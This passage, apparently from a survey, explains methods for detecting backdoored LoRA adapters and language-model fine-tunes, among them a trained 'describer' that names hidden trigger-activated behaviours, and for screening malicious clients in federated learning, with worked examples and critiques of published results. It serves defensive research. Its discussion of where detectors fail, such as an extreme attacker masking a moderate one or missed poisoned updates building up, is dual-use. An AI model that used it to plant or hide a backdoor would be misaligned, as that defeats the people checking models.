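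That other evidence could be a sign of narrow training in general. Longer training can change the shape of an update as well as its size, and a clean adapter trained on one simple rule, such as ending every answer with a company's slogan, might also have a concentrated spectrum. The shadow set has no adapters of this kind. The benchmark's description also doesn't say which tasks the poisoned adapters were trained on, so a difference in task could have helped the detector. A better test would use clean adapters with varied training lengths, learning rates and levels of label noise, including some trained to give harmless fixed responses. Results from TrojAI suggest that this test would be hard. Reese and colleagues found that many of its detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rate and number of epochs, although they worked well across changes of architecture and source dataset.

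### Why size matters less for some detectors

Lelle's results show that the evidence in adapter weights fades as models grow, as TrojAI found, even though these near-perfect scores seem to contradict that finding. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the spread of norms by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, the increase was only a quarter of a standard deviation. It was also almost nine times smaller in absolute terms, and the random seed mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

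The backdoor was stronger on the larger model. With 15 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B model. A larger model can apparently learn the same backdoor with a smaller change to its weights, which fits Reese and colleagues' explanation that spare capacity makes a backdoor easier to hide.

PEFTGuard nevertheless scored close to 100% on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It uses every entry of the matrices it examines and learns from a large collection of examples, while Lelle tested summary statistics one at a time. Large models may still contain the evidence, but spread too thinly to show in a single average. If so, the shortage of example models in TrojAI may partly explain why the evidence fades there. Low rank can't fully explain the difference, because TrojAI's organisers also used LoRA to train some of their models for the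 language-model round.

The spectral detector's results provide little evidence about larger models, because its base models have two or three billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The adapters in its main experiment also appear to change only one layer, so the backdoor could not spread across the network. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried other layers, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart in the early ones.

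### Training a model to describe a fine-tune

A shadow set can have more detailed labels than "clean" and "poisoned". In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe in words what a fine-tune had learned, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

They began by making 4,760 small fine-tunes of a base model, each with its own hidden topic and secret code. One of them, for example, brought basketball into its answers, but only when the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432". They used 4,660 of these fine-tunes to train a second adapter, the describer, and kept 100 for testing. With Mᵢ for a fine-tune, D for the describer, q for the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ for the true topic, training minimises

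L(D) = −(1/n)·Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + D)

Training adds the describer to each fine-tune in turn and makes the combined model more likely to name the right topic. To inspect a new fine-tune of the same base model, the defender adds the describer and asks the question.

Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the 100 held-out fine-tunes, the average was 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 when the fine-tunes were asked directly, without the describer. The describer still scored 4.66 on Qwen3-4B when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt, so it had not merely learned to recognise the code phrase. It also worked on adapters of higher rank than those in its training set. On models with all their weights fine-tuned, it did well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

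The method resembles a meta-classifier in that each fine-tune is one training example, labelled according to the behaviour that the researchers planted in it. However, the describer runs inside the target model and expresses what it detects there in words, rather than relying on a fixed feature function F. The defender can then check this description, as they can check a trigger recovered by trigger inversion.

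The describer can't replace a yes-or-no detector, though. All the fine-tunes in this experiment had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure its false-alarm rate, and it might invent a topic for a harmless fine-tune. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to name the trigger, a secret three-digit code, but it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five base models. They suggest that naming a behaviour is easier because the model only has to produce that behaviour, while finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever recognises it. Khilar's method, by contrast, can recover a trigger word from the weights but not the behaviour that the word sets off.

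The describer also works well only on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second describer on 8,760 fine-tunes that had learned about invented news events, and it summarised new events well. When they tested each describer on the other's kind of fine-tune, the scores fell to between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as with no describer. They blame the lack of variety in the training sets and expect larger, more diverse ones to help.

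Artificial fine-tunes may also leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that needs no shadow set. It runs the base model and the fine-tune on random text and compares their internal activations on the first few tokens. The difference often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding an amplified version of it to the model's activations can make the model write text like its fine-tuning data. A fine-tune that teaches a single topic leaves a strong trace, and an adapter trained only to carry a backdoor might too. An adapter that learned a backdoor along with many other things would be harder for every detector in this section to catch.

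## Detecting malicious clients in federated learning with public data

A federated-learning server has to screen client updates rather than finished models. Each round, it receives a new batch of updates and must select which to include before sending out the next version of the shared model.

Detecting malicious clients is harder than vetting a downloaded model. The shared model keeps changing, so an ordinary update in round 5, when the model is learning quickly, may look very different from one in round 50. Each update also reflects only a few passes over one client's data, and a poisoned update may push the model only slightly towards a backdoor that takes many rounds to install. Honest clients' updates also differ from one another because their data are non-IID.

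Other parts of detection are easier in the federated setting. All clients in a round start from the same weights, which keeps the hidden units in the same order, so the server can compare updates weight by weight. The server also receives many updates at once and can check each against the rest.

### An autoencoder trained on the server's own run

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, use public data to teach a detector what ordinary training looks like. Their method needs no examples of attacks:

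1. The server trains the same kind of model on a public dataset, in the usual centralised way, and saves the weights after every update step.
2. It picks a random set of weights and keeps only those from each saved copy, which turns each copy into a short vector x.
3. It trains a variational autoencoder on these vectors.
4. In each federated round, it takes the same weights from every client's submission, runs them through the autoencoder and records the reconstruction error.
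5. It drops every client whose error is above that round's average and combines the rest in the usual way.

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that code. Suppose one weight is always about twice another in the saved copies. The encoder can then store both as a single number. If a client submits a vector in which the two weights are unrelated, the decoder can't recover both from that number, so the reconstruction error is large.

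In a variational autoencoder the code is partly random. For each entry j of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. With x̂ for the rebuilt vector, the standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ½·Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, which makes the network less likely to memorise each training vector under its own code. Li and colleagues used 100-entry codes.

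The server needs only one shadow training run instead of thousands of shadow models, because every step of the run supplies an example of clean weights. These examples cover the whole course of training, which is one way to deal with a shared model that keeps changing. The server can avoid the problem of shuffled units by starting the central and federated runs from the same weights.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for linear regression. If malicious clients add noise ψ to their updates and have a share fₐ of the total weight in the average, the expected damage to the shared model is fₐ times a quantity proportional to ψ. An attacker can therefore make a small change that does little harm or a large one that the detector should catch. This argument works best for attackers who want to ruin the model, since a backdoor may need a much smaller change to the model's weights.

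### How well it worked

Li and colleagues ran three federated tasks with 100 randomly chosen clients per round. In the MNIST task, most clients had examples of only two of the ten digits. Each client was one writer in FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, and one Twitter user in Sentiment140, a collection of tweets.

Li and colleagues tried two untargeted attacks, each with 30 and with 50 malicious clients. In one, the attackers added random noise to their updates, and in the other they reversed the sign of every number in them. The third attack was targeted, with 20 malicious clients on MNIST and 30 on the other two datasets. On tweets it was a true backdoor, in which the phrase "I ate a sandwich" made the model classify a tweet as positive. On images the attackers tried to make the model classify sevens as fives. The paper calls this a backdoor too, but it has no trigger.

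The table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Dataset and model | Added noise | Reversed signs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FEMNIST, convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment140, recurrent network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The detector found nearly all the crude attacks but was less accurate on two of the three targeted ones. F1 doesn't distinguish missed attackers from wrongly rejected honest clients. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the detector could score 0.87 by catching all 30 but also rejecting nine honest clients, or by rejecting no honest clients but missing seven attackers. The second outcome would be much worse because the seven could keep adding to the backdoor.

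Under both untargeted attacks, the shared model was more accurate with this detector than with two older defences that don't try to identify attackers, the geometric median and Krum. The geometric median replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all the updates. It worked against added noise but not against reversed signs. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It resisted the targeted attacks, but the shared model was less accurate with it whatever the attack, because a single client's update mostly reflects that client's data.

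The main weakness of the experiment is its "public" data. Li and colleagues trained each detector on the test portion of the same benchmark that supplied the clients' data. A real server would have to use a public dataset that only resembles its clients' data, and these results don't show how well the detector would work with such data.

### A threshold that depends on the other clients

Suppose a round has ten clients. Eight are honest, with reconstruction errors that average 1, and two are malicious, with errors of 5. The threshold is the mean of all ten:

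(8 × 1 + 2 × 5)/10 = 1.8

This separates the two groups as long as no honest client has an error above 1.8. Setting the threshold doesn't require knowing the number of attackers or an honest client's usual error, and the threshold adjusts as the model changes.

The same rule rejects honest clients even when there are no attackers, because at least one error is above the mean unless all the errors are identical. If ten honest clients have errors of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, the mean is 1.0 and the server drops the three clients above it.

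When Li and colleagues ran their system with only honest clients, the shared model lost almost no accuracy. This makes sense because the average of 70 honest updates is usually close to the average of 100. But overall accuracy wouldn't show whether the server was rejecting the same people every round because their handwriting or language was unusual.

An extreme attacker can also hide a moderate one. If one of the two malicious clients has an error of 100 instead of 5, the mean rises to 11.3 and the server accepts the other client, whose error is still 5. This was unlikely to happen in Li and colleagues' tests because they used one type of attack at a time.

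Reducing a suspicious client's influence is gentler than excluding it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, had tried this in an earlier version of the detector. It gives client k an anomaly score

Aₖ = (1 + errorₖ)/(1 + smallest error in the round)

and multiplies the client's usual weight in the average by 1/Aₖ². If all eight honest clients have an error of exactly 1, they score 1 and the two malicious clients score 3. With equal amounts of data, the malicious pair's combined share of the average falls from 20% to 2.7%. In the example without attackers, the most unusual honest client (error 1.4) would keep about half the weight of the most typical one.

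The earlier detector used a plain autoencoder, trained on weights that clients had already sent to the server. With 20 FEMNIST writers per round, 30% of them malicious, both the gentler weighting and a threshold at the mean beat the older defences. The threshold version performed almost as well as plain averaging does without attackers. But training on past submissions requires them to be clean, and using public data removes that requirement.

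### When the server also simulates attacks

Li and colleagues' detector learns only from clean models, like the one-class version of MNTD. A federated server can add poisoned examples to the detector's training data, as the full MNTD does, by simulating malicious clients and labelling their updates. Few published detectors do this, and each modifies the basic method.

The closest example is the detector in *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Before federated training starts, the server makes 100 shadow models from a small set of clean "seed" images, some imitating honest clients and others imitating known attacks. It picks one honest shadow model as a reference and runs all the models on the seed images. It then computes two features for each shadow model: the mean squared difference between its class confidences and the reference model's, and the mean absolute difference in confidence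 for the correct class. The server trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on these features to separate honest models from malicious ones.

During federated training, the server sends the seed images to the clients, who must train on them along with their own data. It then computes the same two features for each client's model. The idea comes from membership inference. An honest client's model should be confident on images it was trained on, while poisoning should lower that confidence. The seed images also let the server test clients with very different data on the same images.

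Jiang and colleagues used 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, with seven kinds of attack in the same round. On MNIST with very uneven data, the shared model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for plain averaging without attackers. On German traffic signs, the figures were 87.3% and 99.2%.

The comparison with other defences is less informative. Several of them, including the median, require an honest majority. FLTrust doesn't, but it compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data, and here the server had only 0.01% of the dataset. For MNIST that is seven images, too few to include every digit, and FLTrust reached 27.4%.

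The 92.9% is also hard to explain. The data split usually gives most examples of a digit to one or two clients, so the three honest clients should have only about a tenth of the data between them, and few or no examples of most digits. A model trained on their updates shouldn't recognise all ten digits well. It might if different clients were malicious in different rounds, but that would make the task easier than it sounds.

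FedGuard may also miss backdoors that don't affect the seed images. A client that trains correctly on those images and poisons only its own data could look honest.

### Learning how to combine updates

The server can also learn the aggregation rule itself. Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, simulate whole federated runs on the server's data, with known attackers, and record each client's update xᵢ. They then train a network to estimate the average of the honest updates alone. In use, the network works as follows:

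1. Take the median of each coordinate across all updates as a first estimate, q.
2. Convert q and every update into short vectors, using two small trained networks Q and K, and compute the cosine similarity sᵢ between Q(q) and K(xᵢ). Training pushes sᵢ towards 1 for honest clients and −1 for malicious ones.
3. Give client i the weight wᵢ = exp(c·sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ), with c = 10.
4. Set wᵢ to zero if it is less than half of an equal share. With ten clients, this means any weight below 0.05.
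5. Use the weighted sum of the updates as the new estimate. The server can repeat steps 2 to 5, although one pass was enough to reject the attackers.

With c = 10, a client that scores −1 has about two billionths of the weight of a client that scores 1. The fourth step is still necessary because an attacker could send an enormous update to make up for its tiny weight.

The table gives the attack success rate for a backdoor in CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten clients.

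| Method | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57% | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| Ordinary trained network | 54% | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Wan and Chen's rule | 7% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

The ordinary network hardly helped because it had learned the order in which the attackers appeared in the simulation and couldn't find them when they arrived in a different order. This is the shuffled-units problem, with clients in place of hidden units. Wan and Chen's rule avoids it by scoring every client with the same two networks.

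Wan and Chen also tested the rule on triggers it hadn't seen. The simulated attackers had all used a pattern of red pixels in the top-left corner of the image. When Wan and Chen moved the pattern or widened its gaps, the rule still worked against one or two attackers but not against three or four. They suggest that a strange feature stands out when it appears in one update, but in four of ten it could just mean that several clients have photographs with something in that corner. Their solution is to retrain the rule with more kinds of trigger, as in jumbo learning.

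Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Stackelberg Game* that simulation alone wasn't enough. They used reinforcement learning to train a defence in a simulated federated system with randomly chosen attacks. The defence adjusts how the server combines updates and cleans up the resulting model, rather than labelling clients. The pre-trained defence failed when they used it unchanged, and so did one that learned only during the real run. Pre-training worked when the defence kept learning during real training, for example over 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

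### Learning from early rounds

A server without suitable public data can try to learn what is normal from its clients. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first few rounds contain no attackers. In these "safe" rounds, the server measures how closely the clients' last-layer updates point in the same direction. It splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. It then averages that cluster's mean similarity μ and standard deviation σ over the safe rounds.

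In later rounds, the server computes each client's similarity score and accepts the client only if

|similarity − μ|/σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed cut-off. If μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, it accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8. It therefore also rejects updates that are unusually similar, which could help against attackers who all send nearly the same thing.

This rule doesn't depend on how many attackers are in the round. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 2 rejects about 5% of honest clients, whereas a threshold at the mean would reject half. But μ and σ stay fixed while the shared model changes, so the baseline may become outdated during a long training run.

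Sameera and colleagues tested label-flipping, in which attackers relabel one class as another. They used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. The table shows the shared model's recall on the attacked class after five safe rounds, with 25% of clients malicious. FLAME is an existing defence that combines clustering with added noise.

| Dataset | Krum | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
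| Darknet traffic | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| Network intrusions | 54.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Clothing images | 80.5% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.8% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield did best on all four, but its lead varied with the setting. With 15 safe rounds on the clothing images, it beat FLAME by only 0.3 percentage points. The darknet results are erratic. With five safe rounds, every method had higher recall with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, so the results may depend heavily on which clients were malicious.

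GShield depends on having no attackers in the early rounds it treats as safe. The experiments guaranteed this by adding attackers only after those rounds, but a server can't check it in practice. Public data has its own problems, but an attacker who joins early can't corrupt it.

Some detectors need neither public data nor safe rounds. *FedNIA* (2025) runs client models on random noise and uses an autoencoder to look for unusual internal activations. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) compares client models on generated data.

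### Missed updates add up

A detector that misses only a few percent of poisoned updates may still fail in a system that trains for months. Suppose three of the 100 clients in each round are malicious and the detector catches 95% of their updates. Over 12,000 rounds, it would miss about 1,800 poisoned updates.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call this backdoor leakage in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious, and the attack success rate eventually approached 100% with every one of the range of published defences they tried. The experiments described above ran for at most about 100 rounds where the length is stated, so they can't rule out the same outcome over longer training.

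Wang and colleagues call their own solution "shadow learning", which is confusing because their shadow model is a second copy of the classifier, not a training example for a detector. The server trains this copy only on updates that have passed a filter, and stops early, before the remaining poison can build up. The main model learns from every client, including the malicious ones. If it assigns an input to the class that the attacker is thought to be targeting, the shadow model's prediction is final.

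Early stopping works only if the classifier learns its real task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25%, it learned the backdoor first. The filter therefore only has to reduce the share of malicious clients enough for early stopping to work.

### Secure aggregation hides what the detector needs

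All the detectors so far examine individual updates, but secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing them. In a simple version, each client adds a secret number, called a mask, to every entry of its update, and the clients choose masks that sum to zero. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and −1, and masks of 7, −4 and −3. The server receives 9, −1 and −4, which reveal nothing useful individually but add up to 4, the sum of the original updates. Real systems use modular arithmetic and need extra steps to handle clients that drop out.

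Averaging still works on masked updates. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), plain averaging is the only aggregation rule federated applications use in practice. It offers no protection against malicious clients, since a single client can ruin the shared model with a large enough update.

Cryptography can restore some checks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) explains that clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update has some property, such as a limited size, without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (2025) builds input checks into secure aggregation, so a malicious client can contribute only a vector from an allowed set. These checks stop enormous updates, but reversing an update's signs doesn't change its size, and a backdoor may also fit within the limit.

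*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lets the server prove that it correctly used cosine similarity and a threshold to filter updates. The proofs don't reveal the updates, which clients the server rejected, or how many. This protects clients from outsiders who check the proofs, but the server presumably still has to see the updates to filter them.

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, show that a server can sometimes detect attackers from the totals alone. Their method, PROLIN, relies on the fact that different clients take part in each round. It is also a supervised detector in the shadow-model style:

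1. In each round, the server starts from the current shared model and uses its own data to simulate honest and poisoned updates.
2. It trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell them apart. The classifier's score before its final step, g(u), is a weighted sum of the update's entries.
3. Because g is linear, the score of a total equals the sum of the clients' scores. The server can therefore compute that sum without seeing any individual update.
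4. After many rounds, it works out which clients' scores best explain all the sums.

Suppose clients A and B take part in one round, A and C in the next, and B and C in the third. The sums of their scores are 2, 2 and −2. If each client's score stays the same, the only solution is A = 3, B = −1 and C = −1, which makes A the suspect. Real scores vary from round to round, so PROLIN looks for the most likely explanation instead of an exact one.

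Training a new classifier every round also solves the problem of a changing shared model, but the final decision comes only after many rounds, when the poisoned updates are already in the model. Kerkouche and colleagues tested the method on two untargeted attacks, one that reverses updates and one that trains to increase the error, so their results don't show whether it can find backdoors.

The same calculation can expose honest clients. Kerkouche and colleagues also trained the classifier to recognise whether a client's data included a particular record, and they could again link the result to individual clients. Secure aggregation is supposed to prevent this, so if a server can use PROLIN to find attackers, clients can't rely on secure aggregation to keep their data private.

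## Replacing public data with generated data

A defender may have no public dataset that resembles the target model's data. For example, a group of hospitals may train a model on a type of scan that nobody has published. The defender can instead generate data and train shadow models on it, as earlier detectors did with public data. The defender can also run the submitted models directly on the generated data and reject any that behave oddly, which requires no shadow models or meta-classifier.

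Papers tend to say "synthetic data" both for generated data that train shadow models and for generated data that test models, but the two have different requirements. A shadow model has to learn its task at least roughly, so its training data must contain much of what real data contain. Test data only have to make honest and malicious models behave differently, and can look like nonsense to a person. Most of the published systems below use generated data for testing.

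### Training models on generated data

*De-Pois* (2021) describes a defence that trains a model on generated data to imitate a clean one. The data come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into fake examples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. With E for an average and x for a real example, training looks for

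min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

D raises this total by giving real examples probabilities near 1 and fakes probabilities near 0. G lowers it by producing fakes that D gives high probabilities. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so the user can request a picture of, for example, the digit 7.

*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022) summarises the method in three steps:

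1. Train a conditional GAN on a small set of trusted examples and use it to generate more. An extra network, the authenticator, supervises the generated examples.
2. Train a second GAN, the mimic model, to learn what a clean model's predictions on the enlarged dataset look like. Keep its discriminator.
3. Use the discriminator's scores on the trusted examples to set a threshold, then use that threshold to separate clean examples from poisoned ones.

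De-Pois had an average accuracy and F1 score above 0.9 against four kinds of poisoning, but it classifies individual training examples, not finished models or client updates.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, use generated data to help train a clean reference model, which then screens federated clients. The server holds real records equal to 1% of the training data and generates four times as many. It does this with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that treats the distribution of each column in a table separately from the relations between columns:

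1. Replace each value x in column j with its rank as a fraction, u = Fⱼ(x). Someone older than 84% of the people in the sample gets 0.84 for age.
2. Convert the rank to a position on a standard bell curve, z = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the curve's cumulative distribution. A rank of 0.84 becomes a z of about 1.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the z values, which records how the columns vary together.
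4. Draw a new set of z values from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and reverse the first two steps to get a synthetic record.

In each round, the server compares client k's update uₖ with the reference model's update u_ref and computes a trust score:

trustₖ = max(0, cos(uₖ, u_ref)) · e^(−τ·Gₖ)

Gₖ is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the client's model correctly gives a positive answer. The server measures this gap on its synthetic data. The second factor therefore penalises clients that try to make the model biased, and τ controls how heavily. The server averages only updates whose trust score is above a threshold.

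Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on criminal-justice records (COMPAS) and census records (Adult), with 20% of clients malicious. Under an attack on accuracy, with data spread evenly across clients, plain averaging reached 52.3% accuracy on COMPAS and 76.6% on Adult, while GuardFed reached 65.8% and 83.8%. But the coordinate-wise median, which needs no server data, reached 65.7% and 83.2%. GuardFed had a clearer advantage in fairness on COMPAS, with a gap between groups of 0.047 compared with the median's 0.186, but the median had the smaller gap on Adult.

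When Li and colleagues added generated records to the server's real 1%, up to a total of 10%, accuracy and fairness both improved. On Adult, with attackers present, the gap between groups fell from about 0.07 at a total of 4% to 0.01 at 10%. The experiment does not show how generated records compare with the same number of real ones. The copula can only learn from the real 1%, so the extra records contain no new facts about the clients.

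Neither De-Pois nor GuardFed trains a set of clean and poisoned shadow models, and the other evidence is indirect. Shokri and colleagues' membership attack used shadow models trained on synthetic records and worked, though one version missed nearly half the members. TrojAI's early image models were trained on artificial traffic signs. Detectors trained on those models worked well, but the target models had been trained on the same kind of artificial images.

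Imperfect data may be good enough, since MNTD's shadow models were useful even though they performed their own task badly. A direct test would be to build two sets of shadow models that differ only in whether their data are real or generated, train a detector on each set, and try both detectors on the same real targets. De-Pois and GuardFed don't include this comparison.

### Generators on the server and at the clients

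Systems that test clients on generated data differ mainly in where the data come from. PDGAN trains a GAN on the server, with the shared model as the discriminator. Because the shared model has learned from all the clients' data, it can guide the generator towards similar examples. According to the survey *Federated Learning* (2024), the server then measures the accuracy of each client's model on the generated data and drops any client whose model scores below a set level. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) lists several defences that similarly use GANs to create an "auditing" dataset.

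The clients can also supply the generators. A system named FedGuard, unrelated to Jiang and colleagues' detector of the same name, does this with conditional variational autoencoders. These are variational autoencoders in which, as *FL-CLEANER* (2025) explains, an extra condition guides both the encoder and the decoder. Here the condition is the class label:

1. Each client trains a classifier and an autoencoder on its own data, then sends the server the classifier and the decoder.
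2. The server feeds random codes and chosen labels into the decoders, which turn them into labelled images.
3. The server runs every client's classifier on these images and leaves out those that do badly.

In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), clients also supply generators, but these produce internal features instead of images. Each client splits its model into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features and never leaves the client, and a classifier, which is shared. The client then trains a generator to imitate the extractor's output for each class.

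The generator uses flow matching, a method that learns to move random points until they resemble real data. Take a random point h₀, a real feature vector h₁ and a time t between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small optional noise term, the point on the straight line between them is

hₜ = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

A point that moves along this line has velocity h₁ − h₀. A network v receives hₜ, t and the label y, and training minimises

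‖v(hₜ, t, y) − (h₁ − h₀)‖²

For example, if h₀ = 0 and h₁ = 4, the point at t = 0.25 is 1 and the correct velocity is 4. Starting from a random point and following the velocities that v predicts from t = 0 to t = 1 produces a new feature vector.

The server averages the clients' generators and uses the result to produce labelled features. It runs every client's classifier on them and records two things: the classifier's accuracy, and the average distance between its class probabilities and those of the other clients. It rejects a client if the accuracy is less than half of an equal share of the total, or if the distance is above

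m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where m is the median distance and MAD is the median absolute deviation from m. Suppose seven honest clients have distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14, and three malicious ones have 0.50. The median is 0.13 and the MAD is 0.015, so the cut-off is about 0.20 and the server rejects only the malicious clients. If all the clients are honest and their distances roughly follow a bell curve, this rule rejects almost nobody.

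In tests with ten clients, up to three of them malicious, FedFG kept accuracy on evenly distributed MNIST digits at about 95% under three untargeted attacks. It did not test backdoors. Its clients also keep their own extractors, so its accuracy doesn't depend only on how good the filter is. Some results for the rival methods look erratic. With unevenly distributed digits and one type of attack, the median method reached 10% accuracy with one attacker but 88% with two.

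Wang and colleagues also prove that FedFG's training converges, but the proof assumes that the server correctly identifies the honest clients in each round with probability at least 1 − δ. With the step size they recommend, the penalty for misidentifying clients grows in proportion to δ·√R over R rounds. A constant failure rate therefore does more damage the longer training lasts, as missed backdoor updates do.

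### Condensing the history of the shared model

SafeFL, the system in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, needs no generator network. It uses dataset condensation, which searches for a few artificial examples that have nearly the same effect on training as a large real dataset:

1. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models and averages only the largest cluster. It saves the resulting shared models w(1), w(2) and so on.
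2. It creates 100 artificial examples with inputs X and labels Y.
3. It picks a random saved model w(a) and trains it on these examples for Δ = 15 steps, which gives a model ŵ.
4. It adjusts X and Y to reduce ‖ŵ − w(a + Δ)‖², the squared distance between ŵ and the shared model that the clients had reached 15 rounds later. It repeats steps 3 and 4 between 5,000 and 10,000 times.
5. In every later round, it measures each client model's loss on the finished examples.

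If the search succeeds, 15 training steps on the artificial examples move the shared model to roughly where 15 rounds with the clients did. The examples don't have to look like the clients' data, because SafeFL assumes only that malicious models have unusual losses on them.

The server then applies one of two rules. Under the median rule, it accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. Under the cluster rule, it groups the losses and accepts the clients in the largest group.

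The evaluation covers five image datasets, eleven attacks and ten competing defences. Seven of the defences identify malicious clients, while the other three only limit their influence. The tests used 100 to 400 clients, all of which took part in every round, and 30% of them attacked every time. Training lasted 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, much longer than in most tests of client detectors.

The table gives the share of clients that each detector classified correctly on CIFAR-10. The Trim attack is untargeted. In the Scaling attack, clients enlarge their backdoored updates, and in the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on part of the trigger. In the mixed attacks, clients use different methods. A detector that accepted every client would score 70%.

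| Attack | FLDetector | FLTrust | BackdoorIndicator | SafeFL (cluster rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 96% | 85% | 73% | 100% |
| Scaling | 100% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| DBA | 89% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Trim and DBA | 87% | 88% | 78% | 96% |
| Scaling and DBA | 69% | 76% | 94% | 98% |

Across all five datasets, the cluster rule correctly classified 94% to 100% of clients under these five attacks. The backdoors' attack success rate was at most 6%. SafeFL also scored well against an adaptive attacker.

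The columns for false alarms and missed attackers appear to be swapped in the published error rates. In one row, FLDetector has a false-alarm rate of 100%, no missed attackers and an overall accuracy of 70%. A detector that rejected every client would be right only about the attackers, who made up 30% of clients. An accuracy of 70% fits a detector that accepted every client. With the columns switched back, SafeFL's cluster rule missed at most 10% of attackers and wrongly rejected at most 6% of honest clients in these tests.

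### What the median rule does when few clients are malicious

The median rule rejects about half the clients in every round, however many are malicious. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the best it can do is reject those 10 along with 40 honest ones, so it classifies 60 correctly. In general, if a share f of the clients is malicious and f is at most half, its accuracy can't exceed 50% + f. The reported results on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack are higher than this limit:

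| Malicious clients | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 97% |

The experiments must have used a different rule or a different way of counting errors. The formula for the weights is also flawed because it divides by a total that includes the rejected clients, so the weights add up to less than 1 and would shrink the shared model every round. This may only be a misprint, but the median rule's results are not reliable evidence.

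The SafeFL paper acknowledges that its median rule can reject honest clients whose losses are only slightly above the median, and offers the cluster rule as a remedy. The median rule, like the autoencoder detector's threshold at the mean, may reject the same unusual clients every round. The cluster rule can accept everyone when the losses are close together, and with no attackers it classified 98% to 100% of clients correctly.

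### Random noise

*FedNIA* tests client models on random noise, the easiest data to generate. In each round, the server feeds 100 noise inputs into the shared model and every client's model, and averages the activation of each internal unit across the inputs. It trains an autoencoder on the shared model's averages, with a separate part for each layer so that large layers don't dominate. The server treats a client as suspicious if the autoencoder reconstructs its averages badly.

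Kolouri and colleagues' test with noise images used only a model's outputs. FedNIA instead examines every layer and compares models that have just started training from the same weights, which should make small differences easier to see. In tests with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were malicious, it was more robust than competing methods to mislabelled data, corrupted inputs and backdoors.

The threshold limits how many attackers it can catch. FedNIA rejects clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the attackers' own errors raise both figures. Suppose that honest clients have an error of 1 and malicious ones an error of 5:

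- With 5 malicious clients out of 50, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is 3.8, so the server catches all five.
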